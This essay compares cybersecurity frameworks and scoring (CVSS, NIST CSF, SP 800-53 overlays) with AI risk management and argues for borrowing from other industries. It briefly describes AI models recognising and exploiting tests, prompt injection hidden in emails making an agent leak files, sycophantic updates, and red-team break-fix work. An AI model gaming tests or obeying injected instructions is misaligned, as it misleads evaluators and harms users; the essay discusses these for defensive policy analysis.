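CVSS scores for the same flaw can vary widely. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave a score of 9.1, a "critical" rating, to a flaw in curl, a free program for transferring data. Curl's own security team had rated the flaw low, according to *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), a post by curl's maintainer. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a follow-up survey in which 59 evaluators rated vulnerabilities from the main study again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than they had the first time.

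Critics also question the construct validity of CVSS, or whether its scores measure what organisations use them to measure. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* argues that the formula lacks justification and that scores do not correlate with which flaws attackers exploit. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute complain that organisations use the base score as a measure of risk. A severe flaw can pose little risk if no attacker can reach it.

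Its supporters mostly accept that it is imperfect. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop still thought it useful for helping security teams quickly grasp how severe a flaw is, and most of the evaluators in the 2023 study agreed.

### Records that AI developers lack

Cybersecurity has records of both CVSS scores and real attacks, so researchers can compare them. The criticism that the two do not match is damaging to CVSS, but being able to check is a strength of the field.

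Public identifiers, such as CVE-2024-11053 for a flaw in curl, make it possible to match flaws with attacks that use them. CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Its designers can then compare its estimates with what happened and adjust the model.

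AI developers and researchers cannot yet check whether models that score higher on a biology or hacking test go on to cause more harm, because nobody keeps a comparable record of which models criminals used, for what, and with what result. Incident databases seldom include how many times people used the system without trouble, so readers often can't tell whether ten bad answers came from a hundred conversations, which would be much more worrying, or from a billion.

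A shared identifier would also be harder to design for AI. A flaw in curl is present in particular versions of the program, whereas a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might work in 12 attempts out of 500, on one version of the model and in one harness. A catalogue could record this, but the entry would be a success rate rather than a yes or no, and somebody would have to measure it again after each update.

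Cybersecurity's records are far from complete. According to *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, organisations have largely been unable to estimate their own exposure because the necessary data on defences, incidents and losses were too sensitive to share. The paper proposes cryptographic methods that let companies calculate joint figures while keeping their own data secret. AI developers, who are just as reluctant to show their incident logs to competitors, could try the same methods.

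NIST has started to supply some of what is missing. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 the agency launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, test material that it keeps out of circulation. This should reduce contamination, because a model cannot have memorised questions that its developer never had. The programme won't by itself show that the questions measure the right thing. The October guidance on control incidents may help provide data on outcomes, since it recommends notifying the government. If developers do so consistently, the reports could begin a record like CISA's.

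### A difference of maturity

Most of these problems seem to arise because the field is young. People already know how to check test items, report uncertainty, keep questions secret and run larger trials, but they mostly haven't done so yet. In Ziosi and colleagues' classification of open problems, broken benchmark tasks are a failure of implementation and the dispute over how to score cheating is a lack of scientific consensus, rather than conflicts with established risk management.

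An AI model can recognise a test and exploit it, which a backup cannot do. This is a better candidate for a difference in kind, though security analysts have dealt with something similar for years. Some malware does nothing if it detects that it is running in an analyst's test environment. Analysts responded by making these environments more realistic and by watching programs in ordinary use, and AI developers can do both.

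Better tests may never show how likely a catastrophe is, but that is as true of cyberattacks as it is of AI.

The shortage of good measurements is nevertheless a bigger problem for AI than for cybersecurity, because the people managing AI risk depend on them more. A company can achieve most of the CSF's outcomes, such as testing backups and limiting access, without knowing its risk precisely. But Measure is one of the AI RMF's four functions, and developers use test results under their own safety frameworks to decide when stronger safeguards are necessary. If a test is wrong, the safeguards may come too late. Until the tests improve, a developer can treat an uncertain result as positive, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" without definite evidence. This costs money and annoys customers, but developers can do it without a measurement that nobody knows how to make.

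## The general case for keeping the cybersecurity model

Defenders of the cybersecurity model can answer each alleged difference separately, but they can also make four general arguments. They can argue that AI systems are mostly software, that the layout of a cybersecurity framework suits almost any risk, that cybersecurity is much messier than its critics suppose, and that both fields face opponents who adapt. Each argument justifies keeping only part of the model.

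### AI systems as software

At a NIST workshop on 14 January 2026, Victoria Pillitteri, a supervisory computer scientist at the agency, described AI systems as in many ways "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. She argued that security teams can therefore reuse what they already know, with some modifications, rather than start from scratch.

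Much of this is true. A model's weights are files on a server, and customers reach the model through accounts and passwords. A company can protect all of these much as it protects its payroll system. Reusing existing controls also takes less work than creating new ones. According to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the cybersecurity community told the agency that security chiefs were already overstretched and asked it to build on existing frameworks. A hospital that had to run a separate set of controls for its chatbot might well neglect both sets.

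Maia Hamin, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), said in her slides at the same workshop that some threats to agents overlap with threats to traditional software, while others arise from combining a model's output with software tools. For example, a model that only summarises emails can do little worse than write a bad summary. If it can also open files and send messages, instructions hidden in an email (prompt injection) could make it leak private files. The danger comes from connecting the model to the email program, even though each might be acceptable alone.

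The two speakers' positions were compatible, because Pillitteri allowed for "a little bit extra" and Hamin accepted some overlap. How much extra there is remains an open question. Six days before the workshop, CAISI had asked the public about possible gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches to agents, so NIST evidently considered the question unsettled.

### Control overlays for AI

NIST is trying to work out the answer control by control, using overlays. An overlay adapts NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to a particular technology or setting. Its writers start from a standard baseline, then add, change or remove controls and specify details such as how often to check something. NIST already has overlays for industrial equipment and high-performance computing.

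Pillitteri explained the plan for AI in NIST's blog post *Cybersecurity and AI*. AI needs many of the same controls as other software, so NIST sees no point in repeating them. Many organisations will only use AI and should not have to read controls meant for developers. NIST therefore wants several short overlays, each covering only the controls that need special treatment for one kind of AI.

Under NIST's proposed method, an organisation chooses a use case, assesses its cybersecurity risks, tailors controls to those risks, and looks for gaps in its existing controls. Suppose an insurer lets an agent read claims and make payments. Control AC-6, which limits each user to the access they need, works for the agent much as it does for a clerk. Control SI-10, which requires checking that inputs are valid, is harder to apply. A web form can reject an incorrectly formatted date, but no formatting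 rule can distinguish an ordinary letter from one that contains an instruction meant for the agent. The insurer might therefore require a person to approve large payments.

The overlays are unlikely to settle the wider argument, because NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* limits them to protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. They would not cover the hospital's biased algorithm. The proposed method also assumes that an organisation has already adopted the moderate baseline, which NIST wrote for systems whose failure would not be expected to kill anyone. That baseline is a reasonable starting point for the insurer but a low one for a model that could help someone make a weapon. NIST asked participants whether the baseline captures the risks of AI systems, and where it might miss emergent ones.

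Progress has also been slow. NIST had hoped to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. When it renamed the project on 20 October 2026, the latest draft on the project's page was still an outline from January. That outline covers only predictive AI, which produces forecasts or classifications. It leaves out agents, for which the claim that AI is just software is most doubtful. NIST (2025) also suggested linking the SP 800-53 controls to its draft guidance for developers on misuse, but only "resources pending".

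### What the draft Cyber AI Profile leaves out

NIST is applying the CSF itself to AI through a "community profile", which sets priorities among the framework's outcomes for a group of organisations with similar concerns. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), keeps all six CSF functions and adds considerations under three focus areas: "Secure" (protecting AI systems), "Defend" (using AI for defence) and "Thwart" (resisting attackers who use AI).

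The CSF can absorb a good deal of AI risk in this way, as some examples show:

| Event | Where it fits |
| --- | --- |
| A thief copies a developer's model | Secure |
| Someone plants misleading examples in training data | Secure |
| A security team uses AI to sort thousands of alerts | Defend |
| A criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a bank's staff | Thwart |
| A customer uses a developer's model to help make a weapon | Mostly outside the profile |
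| An update makes a chatbot sycophantic | Outside the profile |
| A hospital's algorithm passes over sicker patients | Outside the profile |

The last three rows are not a flaw in the profile, because Megas and colleagues limited its scope to cybersecurity. They describe the AI RMF as covering the responsible use of AI more broadly, and the AI RMF refers readers to the CSF for help with cybersecurity risks. NIST therefore uses the CSF for part of AI risk and a separate framework for the rest. Anyone who argues that the CSF is enough because AI is software goes further than NIST does.

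Even within cybersecurity, Megas and colleagues accept that AI is harder to deal with than other computer systems. They describe its behaviour and vulnerabilities as more dynamic, more opaque and harder to predict, and point out that some weaknesses are inherent in a model or its training data.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments at the January workshop and in the consultation. It reports that workshop participants thought agents might need special treatment in all three focus areas. They also asked NIST not to make the guidance too specific, in case new technology made it obsolete. It will be difficult to address both concerns, because advice on agents that is general enough to last for years may be too general for a security team to act on. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time among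 the main themes. In November 2026 NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft, according to *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name.

### A layout that fits any risk

If the content of cybersecurity guidance covers only part of AI risk, its form may still cover the rest. "Govern" and "Respond" are as suitable as headings for biased algorithms as they are for stolen passwords. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, worked this idea out for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They proposed that developers of the most capable models adapt three approaches from cybersecurity:

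- The functional approach sorts an organisation's safety work into broad functions and outcomes, as the CSF and AI RMF do.
- The lifecycle approach assigns safety work to each stage of building and running a system, so that developers deal with problems early.
- The threat-based approach catalogues the methods that malicious people use. Ee and colleagues wanted this to include attacks that use AI models on other targets, as well as attacks on the models.

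Suppose that a developer fears a customer will use its next model to help make a biological weapon. It could combine the approaches like this:

| Stage (lifecycle) | What the developer does | AI RMF outcome (functional) | What a catalogue of misuse adds (threat-based) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Leaves out the most dangerous material | MANAGE 1.3: plan responses to the most important risks | Which subjects to leave out |
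| Training | Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests | MANAGE 1.3, again | Which requests to refuse |
| Testing | Measures how much help the model could give | MEASURE 2.6: evaluate safety risks regularly | Which tasks to test |
| Release | Has a named executive decide whether to go ahead | GOVERN 2.3: leaders take responsibility for decisions about risk | Which recent cases to consider |
| Use | Looks for misuse and closes accounts | MANAGE 4.1: monitor the system after release | Which behaviour to look for |

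Each approach compensates for weaknesses in the others. A developer that worked only through the stages might overlook dishonest employees, who are a danger at every stage. One that relied only on the catalogue would miss the sycophantic chatbot, since nobody used it maliciously. The functional approach can address both problems, but Ee and colleagues warn that it can be hard to set priorities within it or tell how well it covers the threats. They still recommend starting there because the AI RMF was the most developed tool available. They also wanted a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier AI, like the roughly 1,000 in SP 800-53. NIST's overlays should provide some of this for security, but much less for misuse.

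However, a form that accepts any content may not constrain the developers who fill it in. The developer in the example could complete every row by testing its model with three easy questions and having an executive approve the results. A competitor that spent six months on rigorous tests would fill in the same rows, and the two documents might look much alike to a customer who was not an expert.

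Ee and colleagues provide a partial reply. They used the functional and lifecycle approaches to look for gaps in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found too little on building a culture of risk management, linking release decisions to the results of risk assessments, and monitoring and incident response after release. People can spot these gaps even if they disagree about what good monitoring looks like. The approaches are therefore useful for finding missing commitments, but much less useful for finding weak tests.

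Cybersecurity frameworks have the same limitation, and organisations outside them supply the minimum standards. US federal agencies must adopt baseline controls under FIPS 200, and the payment card industry imposes a detailed security standard on shops that take cards. If AI policymakers borrow the CSF's layout without comparable minimum standards, they will be borrowing the least demanding part of cybersecurity practice. The layout is also designed for one organisation at a time, so it is better suited to a company's own failings than to harms that arise from competition between companies.

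### Sixty years of security standards

Cybersecurity teams plan for floods and faulty updates as well as hackers, and they have trouble showing that their safeguards work. Critics of using cybersecurity as a model for AI often compare AI with a simplified version of the field, in which every threat is a hacker and a good test can prove a system secure. If AI risks are also varied and AI safeguards are also hard to verify, the two fields are more alike than these critics suggest.

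Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, recounts the history of computer security in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper published by Microsoft. Few people worried about computer security until the 1960s, when "time-sharing" let several people use one computer at about the same time. Defence and intelligence agencies then had to keep classified data from ordinary users of the same machine. Many experts were sure the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success".

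Two well-known cases show that passing such tests can be misleading. In 1995 Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned a US government security rating, but only for a computer that was not connected to a network, so the rating was of limited use to offices that wanted to connect their computers. In September 2013 the retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment card standard. Within three months, thieves stole the details of about 40 million cards from its systems.

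This history supports the cybersecurity precedent only in part. Each cybersecurity failure that resembles an AI failure strengthens the claim that the two risks are alike, but weakens the claim that the cybersecurity frameworks worked. Readers of Baker's account could conclude that AI policymakers should copy security standards because nobody has anything better, or that they should avoid repeating an approach that has disappointed for sixty years.

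Policymakers can probably still copy the standards and try to avoid the particular mistakes. The Windows rating shows the need to test an AI model with the tools and connections that customers will give it, and Target's experience shows why a certificate should not be treated as proof of safety.

### Opponents who adapt

AI developers and security teams both repair their systems repeatedly because people keep finding new ways to defeat them. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, made this comparison in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team describes "break-fix" cycles, in which testers look for harmful behaviour, developers train the model to avoid it, and the testers try again. It does not expect this work to end. The aim, as in cybersecurity, is to make an attack cost more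 than it is worth.

The team expects prompt injection to become less of a threat, as buffer overflows did. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. These errors caused some of the worst security failures of the early 2000s. They still occur, but layers of defence and better design have made them much less of a problem.

CAISI's work gives some support to the comparison with cybersecurity. NIST reports that CAISI found vulnerabilities in the products of three leading US AI companies, including a flaw that could have compromised ChatGPT's agent mode, and that the companies fixed them all. CAISI also found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models, which suggests that defensive work makes a difference. CAISI has some interest in that result, because its duties include promoting American AI standards.

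The history of buffer overflows is less encouraging than it seems, because much of the progress came from preventing the error altogether. Google reported that memory errors, which include buffer overflows, fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as its programmers wrote more new code in languages that prevent most of these errors. Nobody has an equivalent for language models. Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests, including ones it has never seen, but does not make compliance impossible.

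Making attacks more expensive also deters some attackers better than others. A thief who wants money will give up when the theft costs more than it earns, but someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not. Weighing cost against gain also doesn't apply to harms such as the hospital's, where there was no attacker to deter.

### What other industries would supply

Ee and colleagues chose cybersecurity from several high-risk fields because it offers an especially rich set of materials. Their general principle, "defence in depth", comes partly from nuclear power and means using several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. Other industries also have institutions that cybersecurity mostly lacks.

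Aviation would provide a model for approval before use and independent investigation afterwards. A regulator must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. If one crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and it can criticise the regulator too because the two are separate. A similar board for AI could have demanded records after the Hugging Face incident, whereas the outside researchers had to rely on transcripts that OpenAI chose to supply. Certification would be harder to copy because it can take years, by which time a developer may have withdrawn the model.

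AI policymakers could borrow licences and permanent inspectors from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a company may operate a reactor, and it stations inspectors at every working plant. The company therefore doesn't decide for itself how much risk to accept of a disaster that would mostly harm its neighbours. This would be a reasonable model for the few developers whose systems might cause a catastrophe, but it would be far too expensive to apply to every business with a chatbot.

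Banking has useful rules for models that work as designed but do harm anyway. In guidance issued in 2011, US regulators defined "model risk" to include using a sound model for the wrong purpose, and called for people independent of a model's developers to challenge the model. A hospital that followed this advice might have asked why it was using a forecast of cost to measure illness. Regulators also make the largest banks hold extra capital because their failure would hurt many others. Requiring an AI developer to hold extra capital could give it more reason to be careful, but the capital would not undo a harm such as a pandemic.

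People who prefer aviation, nuclear power or banking as a model can idealize them, just as some critics imagine cybersecurity to be tidier than it is. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Banks' many risk models did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. These industries also have less practice than cybersecurity at repairing products every week while strangers attack them. A sensible AI framework could keep the CSF's layout and its controls against attackers, and add independent investigation from aviation, licensing from nuclear power and independent challenge from banking.
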